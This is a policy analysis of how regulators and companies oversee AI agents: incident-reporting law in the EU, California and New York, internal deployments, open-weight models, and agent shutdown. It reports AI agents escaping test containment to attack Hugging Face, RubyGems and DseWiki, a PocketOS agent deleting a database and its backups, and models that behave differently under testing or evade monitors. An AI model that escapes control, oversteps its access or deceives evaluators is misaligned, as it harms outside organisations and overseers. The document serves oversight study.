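- a breach of EU obligations meant to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

DLA Piper notes that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined, and that industry has criticised this. The Code of Practice turns "undue delay" into specific deadlines for the companies that sign it. Their first report is due within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that a developer may leave gaps in its first report if it records what is missing.

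Reporting deadlines run from when the developer learns that its model was involved. OpenAI could therefore have been in compliance over the RubyGems attack until somebody connected it with OpenAI's agents. This gives companies an incentive not to search their records carefully, because finding an incident sooner makes the report due sooner. Counting from the day a reasonably careful developer would have known would remove much of this incentive, but regulators and companies would then argue about what such a developer would have noticed.

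Bastians and Herbosch conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Lawfare, October 2026) that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Whether an incident is reportable depends on the Act's definition. Agents compromised part of Hugging Face's infrastructure, which one can reasonably call serious harm to property, but it would be harder to argue that they irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure.

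Whether a developer must report an incident depends partly on how well the victim protects itself. If the same agents had escaped from the same test and attacked Hugging Face, but its defences had stopped them, OpenAI's controls would have failed just as badly. OpenAI would have had no serious incident to report, however, because nobody would have suffered serious harm. Depending on how the dispute over models still in testing is resolved, some incidents could also be excluded regardless of the harm.

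DseWiki is harder to classify than either version of the Hugging Face case. Thousands of edits to the dormant wiki overwhelmed the site and helped agents get round their restrictions, but any single edit harmed almost nobody. Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, found a similar difficulty in the Commission's draft guidance on high-risk systems, which assumes that one system causes one event. Their example is pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market, which reacted to each other and pushed prices up without any agreement between the sellers.

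Outsiders can sometimes alert the AI Office, but the official channels fit these cases poorly. According to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), the public complaints tool doesn't cover the duties of general-purpose model developers. Companies that build products on the model have a separate channel for those duties, and people with a professional connection to a developer can use an anonymous whistleblowing tool. The DseWiki moderator belonged to neither group. They could still have written to the Office, but would first have needed to know that the spam came from OpenAI's agents.

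### What OpenAI told the European Commission

On 31 July, Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told them about their hacking incidents before disclosing them publicly (The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). OpenAI had told them about the Hugging Face attack. The record on the other incidents is less clear.

In early September, the Commission's spokesman Thomas Regnier responded to questions about DseWiki by confirming that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI and was examining it. He did not say when it had arrived. Infobae took the report to be about DseWiki. In *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (2026), Bas Hennis of the training company Future Prep wrote that the Act may not have required the report.

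Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on 18 September, contradicts Infobae, saying that OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident but not the one involving the German website, DseWiki. Regnier might have been referring to the Hugging Face report, or OpenAI might have reported the DseWiki incident only after the researchers published. It seems more likely that OpenAI did report the DseWiki incident, since Regnier had just been discussing it, but his statement does not show when.

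A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the RubyGems incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had not submitted a formal report. Euractiv inferred that OpenAI may be interpreting the duty to report narrowly, though the Commission did not endorse that inference. Failing to file a report breaks the law only if the incident was serious enough to require one. OpenAI says its agents used RubyGems for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm they had tried to exploit security flaws. If that account is correct, OpenAI may not have been required to report the incident.

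By 24 November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk. As the uncertainty over DseWiki shows, outsiders cannot check whether a company has met its reporting duty if neither the company nor the regulator publishes a list of what the company has reported. According to Fortune (2026), New York legislator Alex Bores asked whether OpenAI had stonewalled Congress while answering the EU, and whether this proved the need for mandatory rules.

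### Reporting rules in California and New York

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| What triggers a report | A "critical safety incident" | A safety incident, on a definition that amendments brought closer to California's |
| Normal deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred |
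| Urgent cases in California | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | – |

California's definition is narrow. It covers cases where a developer loses control of a frontier model, or where someone steals or tampers with its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), but only if somebody dies or suffers bodily injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The Hugging Face attack meets none of these tests on the known facts.

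The remaining trigger doesn't require any harm. A developer must report a model that uses deception to subvert its controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. This is the closest either state comes to making developers report near misses. But it may not cover an agent that openly exploits a gap in its restrictions, because that agent has not necessarily deceived anyone. The agents on RubyGems, for example, openly put "oai" in hundreds of package names.

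California does better than the EU on who may report incidents. SB 53 requires the state's emergency services office to accept reports from members of the public as well as developers, so a wiki moderator who suspected an AI laboratory of causing an incident could report it to the office. The public learns less, because the law exempts incident reports from public records requests and provides for anonymised annual summaries instead.

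The deadlines in all three places are short enough to be useful. If the rules had clearly covered the DseWiki incident, and OpenAI had recognised it on 21 June, New York's deadline would have been 24 June, the Code's five-day deadline 26 June, and California's 15-day deadline 6 July. Even a report filed on the last of these dates would have arrived three days before the attack on Hugging Face began.

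A report in June might not have prevented the attack. Von Arx and colleagues believe that different groups of agents were responsible for the two incidents, and three days is very little time for a public authority to act. But it would have given officials a reason to ask whether other agents had also found ways out. The main weakness of these rules is therefore that they don't require some incidents to be reported at all, so the 72-hour deadline doesn't apply to them.

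### The case for reporting near misses

An authority that hears only about serious harm lacks the early signals that Ashby's thirsty animal relies on. Suppose that each time a developer loses control of agents, there is a 2 per cent chance of serious harm. The chance that n losses of control produce no serious incident is

0.98ⁿ

If each loss of control independently had a 2 per cent chance of being reported to the authority, there would be a 67 per cent chance that the authority had received no report after 20 losses of control. After 80, roughly the number OpenAI has admitted to California, the chance would be 20 per cent. The 2 per cent is invented, but it illustrates how easily the authority could mistake a developer that keeps losing control for one that never does.

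The EU already collects some of this information. The Code asks signatories to include data on near misses in a serious incident report if they seem connected with the incident, so an authority learns of these warning signs only after the harm has happened.

Reports could overwhelm regulators, as opponents worry, if "near miss" means every action a policy engine blocks. An agent may try a forbidden web address hundreds of times a day without endangering anybody. A narrower definition would cover only cases where an agent gets past a restriction the developer was relying on to contain it. If 30 developers each filed 100 such reports a year and an official spent four hours on each, the work would take 12,000 hours, or seven or eight full-time staff, which the EU can afford. Developers could report the blocked attempts as quarterly totals.

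Legal exposure is a harder objection. The law firm Latham & Watkins warns that companies that fail to report can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and may also face civil claims from users. But a report can also provide evidence for a lawsuit, as OpenAI's disclosures did for California's, so a cautious lawyer might advise a company to investigate as little as it can. Digital Trends' *Another can of worms opens about AI agents going rogue* relays a claim that legal advisers at OpenAI resisted widening the inquiry into its agents' escape. OpenAI says the claim is false, but the incentive would exist either way.

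For decades, pilots and other aviation workers in the United States have been able to report near misses to a confidential system run by NASA, which has no power to punish them. The aviation regulator will usually waive the penalty for an unintentional violation if they report it within ten days, but this protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examines nine safety-critical industries and treats whether reports should go to a regulator or a non-regulatory agency as one of the main design questions for AI.

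The aviation model will not transfer perfectly to AI companies. It protects thousands of individuals, and removing a pilot's name usually makes the report anonymous. Only a few companies train the most capable models, so readers could often guess which one filed an unnamed report. A company also has far more to gain from immunity than a pilot does, and might report a gap in its controls mainly to avoid penalties for leaving it open.

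A reasonable compromise would bar regulators from using a promptly filed near-miss report as evidence for a fine, but let them penalise a developer that hides a near miss or fails to fix the fault. The protection should not cover serious incidents or take away a victim's right to sue. Some developers would still report less than they should, so outside researchers and whistleblowers would remain a necessary check.

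Developers should also have to tell the organisation whose systems their agents entered or tried to enter, even if no harm resulted. This would not add to regulators' workload. RubyGems needed that information more urgently than the EU did, because RubyGems had to fix the vulnerability.

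## Which systems outside authority does not reach

A duty to report an incident, or to warn its victim, applies only to systems that the law covers. OpenAI's agents were in the company's own training and tests when they attacked other organisations. Soares reports that Google disclosed a similar case on 18 September, in which a Gemini model entered three real companies' systems during a cybersecurity test. No customer was using the agents in either case. Legislators wrote much of the law on AI for products that customers use, so it is unclear how much of it applies to models that are in training, in testing or used only by their developer's staff.

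### A law built around the market

The EU AI Act borrows its structure from product safety law, and two events trigger most of its duties. Mishcon de Reya reproduces the definitions: "placing on the market" means first making a system or general-purpose model available on the EU market, while "putting into service" includes supplying a system for the developer's own use. These triggers suit a product like a toaster, which can't start a fire until someone plugs it in, but a model can attack someone else's computer during training, and its developer may use it for months before selling it.

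*Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. The paper also cites METR's estimate, from early 2026, that the best internal models were about two months ahead of the best public ones. Even a gap this short means that the most capable models are usually ones outsiders have not yet seen.

The Act applies to general-purpose models once a developer places them on the market, and its article on scope does not mention putting a model into service. A developer could therefore argue that the Act does not cover a model only its own staff use. Pistillo's best reply is that to get useful work from a model, the developer has to build it into a system with tools and permissions, and using that system in-house arguably puts it into service. Under Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, a developer who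 does this should be treated as having placed the model on the market. The Act would then cover a coding agent that a laboratory's engineers use internally in Dublin.

The Act exempts systems made solely for scientific research and development. Pistillo reads this exemption narrowly, by analogy with the EU's chemicals law, which treats small, controlled scientific experiments differently from research aimed at a product. On his reading, a model that researchers train to deceive so that they can study deception would be exempt, but one that helps build the next commercial model would not. He admits that the boundary is blurred, since a basic discovery may end up in next year's product, and he regards the whole question of internal use as open.

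Recital 97 of the EU AI Act does not settle whether the obligations for models with systemic risk apply before release. As quoted by Mishcon de Reya, it says that these models "should always be subject to the relevant obligations", and then excludes models used before their release solely for research, development and prototyping. The Commission can cite the quoted statement to apply the obligations to an unreleased model, and a laboratory can contest that by citing the exclusion.

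Another exemption covers research and testing before release, but not "testing in real world conditions", according to the text on Mishcon de Reya's site. The Act defines such testing as a trial outside a laboratory or simulation, carried out to gather data on the system. Although Hugging Face is a real company, OpenAI could argue that the case falls outside this definition because OpenAI planned a contained test and its agents left the containment without permission.

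### Duties that start before the powers do

The Commission says that a developer's duties cover a model's whole life. According to its guidelines, quoted in PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, that life begins at "the start of the large pre-training run", the long first stage of training. This works well for a model that the developer later sells, because the company cannot excuse careless testing on the grounds that it happened before sales began.

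Outside authority works less well for a model that never goes on sale. The guidelines on the EU's AI Act require documentation for "each model placed on the market". If OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra, which it shelved this autumn, the AI Office would probably have to rely on Recital 97 to show that the Act applied. The European Commission's *General FAQ* counts internal use as placing on the market if it is essential to a product or service for others, or affects people's rights in the EU. The FAQ also says that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

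Gianmarco Gori, the Brussels legal researcher, told Soares that experts have yet to agree on what the AI Office can do about a model its developer is still testing, because the Act is "product legislation". The problem is clearest for the Office's strongest powers, since it can't withdraw a model from the market before the model is released. Requests for information and fines don't depend on the model being on the market, so before release the Office may be better able to question and fine a developer than to stop a test.

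The obvious remedy is to amend the Act to cover every model above the computing threshold from the start of training, whether or not the developer sells it, and to let the Office suspend dangerous tests. The best objection is that the EU's authority over an American laboratory rests mainly on the laboratory's business in Europe, while this amendment would let the EU stop an experiment in California on a model that Europeans might never use. The EU could avoid some of that difficulty by making safe testing a condition for selling the developer's other models in Europe, though enforcing that condition would also hurt European customers.

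### Four regimes compared

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares the wording of the AI Act and its Code of Practice, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a US Senate bill. It examines whether each covers internal use, when a developer must reassess a model that keeps changing, and what the authorities can find out.

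| Regime | Does it cover internal use? | When must the developer reassess? | What does the authority learn? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Probably, once the model is part of a system in use | When capabilities change materially, as the developer judges | A high-level safety framework and serious incidents; detailed model reports only on market release |
| California SB 53 | Yes, but "extensive" internal use has no definition | Every quarter for internal risks; the developer decides which model changes need disclosure | Confidential summaries, without the underlying test data |
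| New York RAISE Act | As in California, for models with a link to New York | As in California | The same summaries, plus a register of developers but not of their internal models |
| Senate bill | On paper, but its ban applies only to release outside the company | Annual updates to Congress | Code, data and model weights on request |

The Senate bill would give officials the widest power to obtain information, though perhaps they would rarely be able to use it. They could demand a company's model weights, but they would first have to know that the company had a model worth asking about. Kwon and Casper point out that this is circular, because an authority needs certain facts to establish its jurisdiction but cannot demand them until it has jurisdiction. New York's register partly solves this problem, since officials can at least use it to find out whom to ask.

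Letting developers decide which changes are material is also risky, because internal models can change every day. If a developer makes 20 small improvements, each raising some dangerous capability by 3 per cent, the total increase is 81 per cent (1.03²⁰ ≈ 1.81). If it compares each version only with the previous one and ignores any change below 10 per cent, it would never have to reassess the model. Comparing each version with the last one it reported would fix this with little extra work.

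Kwon and Casper studied the text of the laws, not their enforcement, so they can show where a developer might escape but not whether any has. Their reading of the AI Act also relies heavily on Pistillo's, so the agreement between the two papers adds little support. But their evidence on the American laws is direct, since anyone can check that the statutes don't define "extensively."

One proposed remedy is to apply duties according to what a system does, such as whether the company relies on its work or gives it access to sensitive infrastructure. The main objection is that regulators would depend on the company's own description of what the system does. A limit on the total computing power used to run a model would be easier to verify, but it would cover some harmless systems and miss some dangerous ones.

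### What developers could disclose

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers disclose the capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance of their internal models. The proposal also covers publicly sold models if the developer uses them for sensitive work such as building or testing other models. This is sensible, because the version staff use may have fewer safeguards and far more access than the version customers buy.

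Their most useful questions are how long internal agents run without human direction (seconds, minutes, hours or days), what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and whether the developer has tried to make a model fool its own monitors. They also suggest reporting benchmark scores at each major internal update, and at least every 90 days.

Some evidence suggests that outsiders would find problems the developer had missed. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and discovered several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic chose to give him access, and one exercise at one company isn't enough to establish how common such weaknesses are.

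Disclosure could intensify competition, which seems a better objection than the usual one about trade secrets. If a laboratory announced that it had moved half its computing power to automated research, its rivals might rush to do the same. Details of the monitoring could also help a misbehaving model evade it. Charnock and colleagues propose publishing only summaries and giving the details to regulators or trusted evaluators in confidence. That answers much of the objection, but the public would have to trust the regulator to read the reports and act on them. They also argue that developers benefit when outsiders find worrying practices early, but this is less convincing because a finding may lead to a fine or a lawsuit.

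### Agents that the security department has not listed

Companies that use AI have a similar problem, because their security departments can control only the agents they know about. At least three kinds of agent tend to be missing from their inventories.

An employee may paste a contract into a chatbot through a personal account, perhaps on her own phone. The company does not own the account, so it cannot read the log or shut the account down. Another employee may install a browser extension that reads his email and drafts replies. The extension works inside his logged-in session, so its requests reach the mail server under his name. A supplier may also add an agent to accounting software the company bought years ago. The security department approved the software before it could act by itself, and nobody asked for a new review when an update added the agent.

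Akamai, which sells security services, explains in a white paper that ordinary monitoring misses such agents because they often work through access an employee has granted, and because data can pass from one cloud service to another without crossing the company's network. This explanation is plausible, but Akamai gives no figures for how often any of this happens. It recommends monitoring inside the browser, which a security vendor would have a commercial interest in selling.

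Good figures are scarce. A 2024 survey by Microsoft and LinkedIn found that 78 per cent of people who used AI at work brought their own tools. The figure is old, it covers all AI tools, not just agents, and Microsoft sells companies an approved alternative. The newer surveys of agent monitoring described earlier are no better, because a security department cannot report agents it does not know about.

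A company could estimate its own hidden agents with a method that ecologists use to count fish. It makes two lists by different means, say from network records and from a scan of browsers, and counts the overlap. If the lists contain n₁ and n₂ agents, with m on both, the total is roughly

N ≈ (n₁ × n₂) ÷ m

If one list has 60 agents, the other has 50, and 30 are on both, the estimated total is 100. The company has found 80 different agents, so about 20 are still hidden. The method assumes that being on one list does not make an agent more likely to be on the other. But conspicuous agents will probably be on both, so the true total is likely to be higher. An agent on a personal phone may have no chance of being on either list.

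Companies usually respond by searching more thoroughly, but browser monitoring records much of what employees do and covers only the company's own devices. Guarding the data may be better. A company can require approval before employees give outside software access to their work accounts, and can block confidential files from opening on personal devices. But strict controls can encourage people to find ways round them, such as retyping a paragraph into a phone. Offering a good approved tool should reduce the temptation.

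A company that buys software with built-in agents can insist that new agent features stay off until it has reviewed them. But a company that uses hundreds of software products may receive more review requests than it can examine, and approval would then become a formality.

### Models that anyone can run

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and whoever runs a copy controls its instructions, tools and logs. A hospital may prefer such a model because patient data never leaves the building, and the hospital's security department can watch the agent closely. A regulator has less control, because no single company can correct every copy or switch them all off.

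The AI Act covers these models. According to the European Commission, a developer that releases a model under a genuinely free and open licence is exempt from some paperwork, including technical documentation for the authorities, unless the model poses systemic risk. The Act is weaker after release, when other people modify the model.

Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a hypothetical model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the threshold would be 10^25. A group that used 10^21 operations to stop the model from refusing dangerous requests would use one ten-thousandth of that amount. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), from the law firm blog Technology's Legal Edge,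 describes institutions whose fine-tuning quickly and materially changed what an open-weight model could do, using far less than a third of the original computing power.

Lawmakers could instead regulate modifications by how much they change a model's capabilities. That would measure danger better, but the people most likely to remove safeguards are also the least likely to test the modified model and report the results. Small firms that adapt models for honest purposes would bear most of the burden.

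Agents that run locally are also harder to detect from outside. Bollinger and colleagues consider traffic to the few cloud companies that run the most capable models the most reliable place to look for an out-of-control agent, but an agent that runs entirely on its owner's machines doesn't produce that traffic. They conclude that less is visible from outside as agents move from the cloud to hybrid arrangements and then to local computers. Cloud companies could still report suspicious customers who rent chips to run open models, but they would have to look into their customers' work to do so.

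That leaves the period before release, when the developer can still decide not to publish the weights. A law could require the developer to test what the model would do with its safeguards removed, and to withhold the weights if the results were bad enough. Supporters of open models object that this would deprive researchers, small companies and hospitals of useful tools while a developer in another country published something similar. This is a strong objection when comparable weights are already available, but a weak one for a model well ahead of them, because released copies cannot be recalled.

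### Developers and servers abroad

Foreign developers must comply with the AI Act if they sell in the EU, and most must appoint a representative there. Pistillo thinks the Act might even cover a system running abroad if the developer's European staff use its output.

This does little about a laboratory with no European business. If its agents broke into a hospital in Lyon during a test, it would be hard to argue that the hospital had "used" their output. The Commission might have nobody in Europe to question and no assets to fine. French prosecutors could investigate the break-in, but the logs would be on servers in another country, whose authorities might take months to help or refuse. New York's law applies only to models that developers build, deploy or operate at least partly in the state.

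The standard remedy is an international agreement. Uuk reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, is pursuing one through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, partly because incidents such as the Hugging Face attack often cross borders. The civil-society groups that wrote to EU leaders in November also want Europe to back an international Technology Stability Board for AI, which Canada has proposed. Laboratories that want to avoid the agreement could move to a country outside it, but an agreement among the few countries that host the largest developers would still cover most of the immediate risk. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen concedes that even talks with Congress will take time.

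### Taking the developer's word

Some systems fall within the law's scope but still escape it because the authority relies on developers to report them. Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the computing threshold for systemic risk, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue at the same time that the model poses no such risk. The Commission can reject that argument, but it cannot easily rule on a model that nobody has declared.

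Checking the computing power would take at least two independent estimates. The amount used in training is roughly

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, that it trained on. A developer that declares 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens has used about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold of 10^25.

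An inspector could compare this with the hardware. Suppose the developer rented 5,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and ran them at 40 per cent of capacity. They would finish the declared training in 52 days. If the rental records show 70 days of work at that rate, the chips performed about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, which is over the threshold. The extra 18 days might be undeclared training, but they might also be failed experiments or work for customers.

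To tell these apart, the inspector would need records of which jobs ran on which chips, and a way to check that they had not been falsified. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a fingerprint of the model they are training. The developer would keep a record of the training, and an inspector would rerun short pieces of it to see whether the fingerprints matched. This would require changes to the chips' software or hardware, and an inspector who could account for all the large clusters. If the ban on seeing the models' design extends to the number of parameters, METR's evaluators at Anthropic could not do the simpler check either.

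Test results are easier to verify, but only with access to the model. The evaluator has to confirm that it has the version the developer tested, which it can do with a hash of the weights. It also needs the same tools, fresh tasks that the model did not meet in training, permission to switch off safeguards that an attacker might remove, and enough attempts. If a model's true success rate on a hacking task is the 5 per cent its developer reported, an evaluator would see six or more successes in 50 attempts only about 4 per cent of the time. Seeing six would justify asking for the developer's records, but not accusing it of lying. A model that detects that it is being tested and behaves differently could mislead both the developer and the evaluator.

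The open letter's signatories want the EU to build the capacity for such checks. The most serious objection is that every inspector with access to a model's weights or training records is another person a spy could bribe or hack. Inspectors could work on the developer's premises and take away only their conclusions, as bank examiners often do with sensitive records. Even perfect accounting would miss dangerous models trained with less computation than the threshold. The European Commission can designate such a model itself, including after an alert from its scientific panel, but somebody has to tell one of them that the model exists.

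## Whether outsiders can stop an agent or change a developer's conduct

An outside overseer that knows about a dangerous agent and has authority over it still has to act in time. In 2026, agents did their harm within hours or days, while public authorities usually took months to respond.

| Event | Time |
|---|---|
| An intruder using AI moves from one computer to another | 27 seconds |
| An agent's advice exposes data inside Meta (March) | Two hours |
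| Anthropic disables two models after a US government order (June) | About a day at most |
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face (July) | About two and a half days |
| The AI Office sends developers its first formal requests | 46 days after that attack began |
| California sues OpenAI | 130 days after it began |
| The AI Office opens a formal investigation | Not yet, after 148 days |

The 27-second figure comes from the security company CrowdStrike. Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi use it to argue that a person who must read an alert, assess it and withdraw access cannot intervene in time. Their argument holds for a single fast step, but many attacks have thousands of steps. According to EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026), Hugging Face's logs contain about 17,600 actions by the attackers from 9 to 13 July, or roughly one every 12 to 25 seconds. At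 that rate, a security team that noticed the attack early and took ten minutes to cut the agents off would have allowed only 25 to 50 more actions. A slow response can therefore prevent most of a long attack, though not a deletion that takes one command.

### Shutting down an agent

To stop the wholesaler's payments agent, the security department has to end the running program, but the software that manages agents often restarts any that stop. The department also has to revoke the agent's credentials, or a second copy could keep creating payments. It has to close open sessions too, because a bank's website that has already checked the credentials may accept instructions until the session expires.

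Delegated tasks are probably the easiest to miss. The agent may have asked another agent to follow up with a supplier and scheduled a payment for Friday, and both tasks can continue without the first agent running. The department can find these tasks only if its logs link them to the agent that created them.

Revoking an agent's credential can take effect very quickly. When Zuplo, which sells gateways between agents and their tools, revoked an agent's token in the middle of a task, the gateway rejected the next call. But a gateway cannot stop calls that bypass it, and some systems don't check for revocation and accept a token until it expires.

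The order of these steps may also matter, because an agent that loses one credential during a shutdown might try to work around the problem. In May, an agent at PocketOS, which makes software for automotive businesses, ran into mismatched credentials during a routine task and responded by deleting the company's production database and backups, according to IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?*. It seems safer to cut the agent's network connection first, then revoke its access, and end the process last.

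### What a shutdown cannot undo

A shutdown could have saved PocketOS's database only if it came before the deletion. The agent could delete the backups too, and the company's chief executive said the agent had blanket permission to run such commands without asking a user to confirm them. A backup that the agent's credentials could not reach would have helped more than a faster shutdown.

Companies can misjudge a risk even when they would bear the loss, as PocketOS did when it left its own database exposed. The case therefore also qualifies the economic argument for regulation, which implies that companies will guard against harm they suffer themselves.

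A company can make some actions reversible by delaying them. Its software can hide a deleted file for a week before erasing it, or hold each payment for an hour. The delay does little harm when nobody needs the result at once. A secret leaked by email can't be taken back once the recipient has read it, so the company would have to hold outgoing emails too.

Shutting down the agent would not have ended the exposure at Meta either. The agent's forum post had led to engineers getting access they should not have had, and Meta needed to withdraw that access whatever it did about the agent. The exposure also went unnoticed for the two hours, so a faster off switch would have made no difference.

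### How many companies can stop their agents

Kiteworks, a data security company, reported in 2026 that 60 per cent of organisations cannot quickly terminate a misbehaving agent and that 55 per cent cannot isolate AI systems from the rest of their network. Zuplo quotes both figures without a sample size and warns that they come from a vendor. Kiteworks and Zuplo both sell products that companies are more likely to buy if they feel unprepared. "Quickly" is vague, since a company that needs ten minutes could reasonably answer either way.

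IT Brew cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 65 per cent of enterprises reported at least one agent-related incident that led to data exposure, disruption or financial loss. IT Brew gives no sample size or sponsor for the survey. The Alliance is an industry association whose members include security companies, so it too has an interest in the subject.

Even an accurate 65 per cent would say little about how dangerous each agent is. If a company runs n agents and each independently has a chance p of causing an incident, the chance of at least one incident is

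1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

This equals 65 per cent if p is about 10 per cent at a company with 10 agents, or about 1 per cent at a company with 100. Agents could therefore become ten times safer without changing the survey result if companies used ten times as many of them.

A company would learn more from a drill. It could give a harmless test agent the same permissions as a real one, let the agent delegate some tasks, order a shutdown without warning the staff, and time how long the last task takes to stop. An insurer or regulator could ask for the result, which would be much harder to exaggerate than a survey answer.

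### Why human approval weakens as volume rises

A company can require a person to approve each risky action before the agent takes it, rather than rely on shutdown, but the reviewer has less time for each request as the number of requests grows.

Suppose a reviewer has four hours a day for approvals and one request in 100 is harmful. Suppose also that the chance of noticing a harmful request after studying it for t minutes is 1 − e^(−t/4), so each extra minute helps less than the one before.

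| Requests a day | Minutes for each | Chance of noticing a harmful request | Harmful requests approved each day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 | 95% | 0.01 |
| 60 | 4 | 63% | 0.2 |
| 240 | 1 | 22% | 1.9 |
| 960 | ¼ | 6% | 9.0 |

Requests rise 48-fold from the first row to the last, but harmful approvals rise about 900-fold. The numbers are invented, and a skilled reviewer would do better, but harmful approvals grow faster than requests whenever attention is limited.

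Real reviewers may do worse than the model because of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's suggestion over one's own judgement. In Security Management's *The Authority Gap*, Steve Tidwell, a director of threat management in the aerospace and defence industry, argues that people who review agents at machine speed end up approving requests without scrutiny. He offers no measurements, but his explanation is plausible, because a reviewer who has approved 99 good requests in a row has little reason to expect the next one to be bad. Waiting for approval also slows the work, which tempts companies to give agents blanket permission, as PocketOS did.

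Tidwell would have people check the rules agents follow and leave individual actions to automatic controls. One of his controls is canary data, such as a fake design file that no legitimate task requires. Opening the file sets off an alarm, and the system can withdraw the agent's access before anyone reads the alert. This is fast enough to keep up with an agent, but an agent with a good reason to search a whole database might also open the file. Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi similarly propose a gateway that would decide on each action in under a tenth of a second, but they have not tested it. People would still be useful for approving the few irreversible actions.

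### The AI Office's first four months

A security department can at least practise shutting down its own agents. The AI Office has to act through the companies that train the models, and so far it has only asked them questions.

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 2 August | The Office gains its enforcement powers over general-purpose models |
| 24 August | It sends its first formal requests for information |
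| 1 September | The Commission confirms requests to more than 30 companies |
| By 14 October | The Office sends requests to OpenAI and Anthropic |
| 6 November | It sends both companies more questions about their incidents |
| 24 November | Both companies' replies have arrived |
| 4 December | Bloomberg reports plans for formal investigations |

Accounts differ on the date of the first requests for information. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The earlier date is more likely because Borak (2026) reported on the requests on 26 August, in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) covered the later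 announcement, on 1 September.

According to Mondaq, the Office's requests to 30 companies concerned transparency and copyright, and went to companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The figure therefore overstates the Office's work on dangerous agents. The Office sent separate requests about safety to developers of some of the most advanced models.

OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given the Office documents about their incidents. In *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, Constantin (2026) repeats, without verifying it, a Euronews report that the Office judged these documents insufficient and sent formal requests. The November questions covered how many incidents there had been, which of them affected Europe, and how the companies had changed their practices. Uuk adds that the Commission also wanted to know about reports that new models are becoming technically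 harder to monitor.

These are basic questions to be asking four months after the attack on Hugging Face. Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen admitted that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She said the companies sometimes do not know what their agents are doing. If so, stronger powers to demand documents will not help much until developers keep better track of their agents.

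Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites people familiar with the matter who expect formal investigations of both companies to begin in December or January. The Commission says only that it has sent requests and is assessing the replies. The same people suggest the incidents could count as failures to assess risk during internal research. That argument might help the Commission overcome the Act's research exemption, though OpenAI and Anthropic would presumably contest it. Bloomberg also notes the investigations could worsen relations with Donald Trump, who accuses the EU of using its technology laws against American companies.

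As of 4 December the Office had not publicly ordered any developer to reduce a risk, restricted a model or fined anyone. Its caution is partly excusable, because a fine based on incomplete facts might not survive in court and the Office's legal authority over models in testing is uncertain. Still, it did not need a full count of incidents to ask for better containment of tests.

### Too few people to evaluate models

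*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the staff of the AI Office's evaluation unit at 36. Other counts are similar: tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, which draws on Politico, gives 37, and Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the safety unit had more than 40 of the Office's 140-plus staff (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*).

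It is unclear how much the unit has grown. AsiaOne's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* reported at the end of July that the Office was adding 38 people. The unit would double if all 38 were new and joined it, but the number is so close to the other staff figures that it may refer to existing staff.

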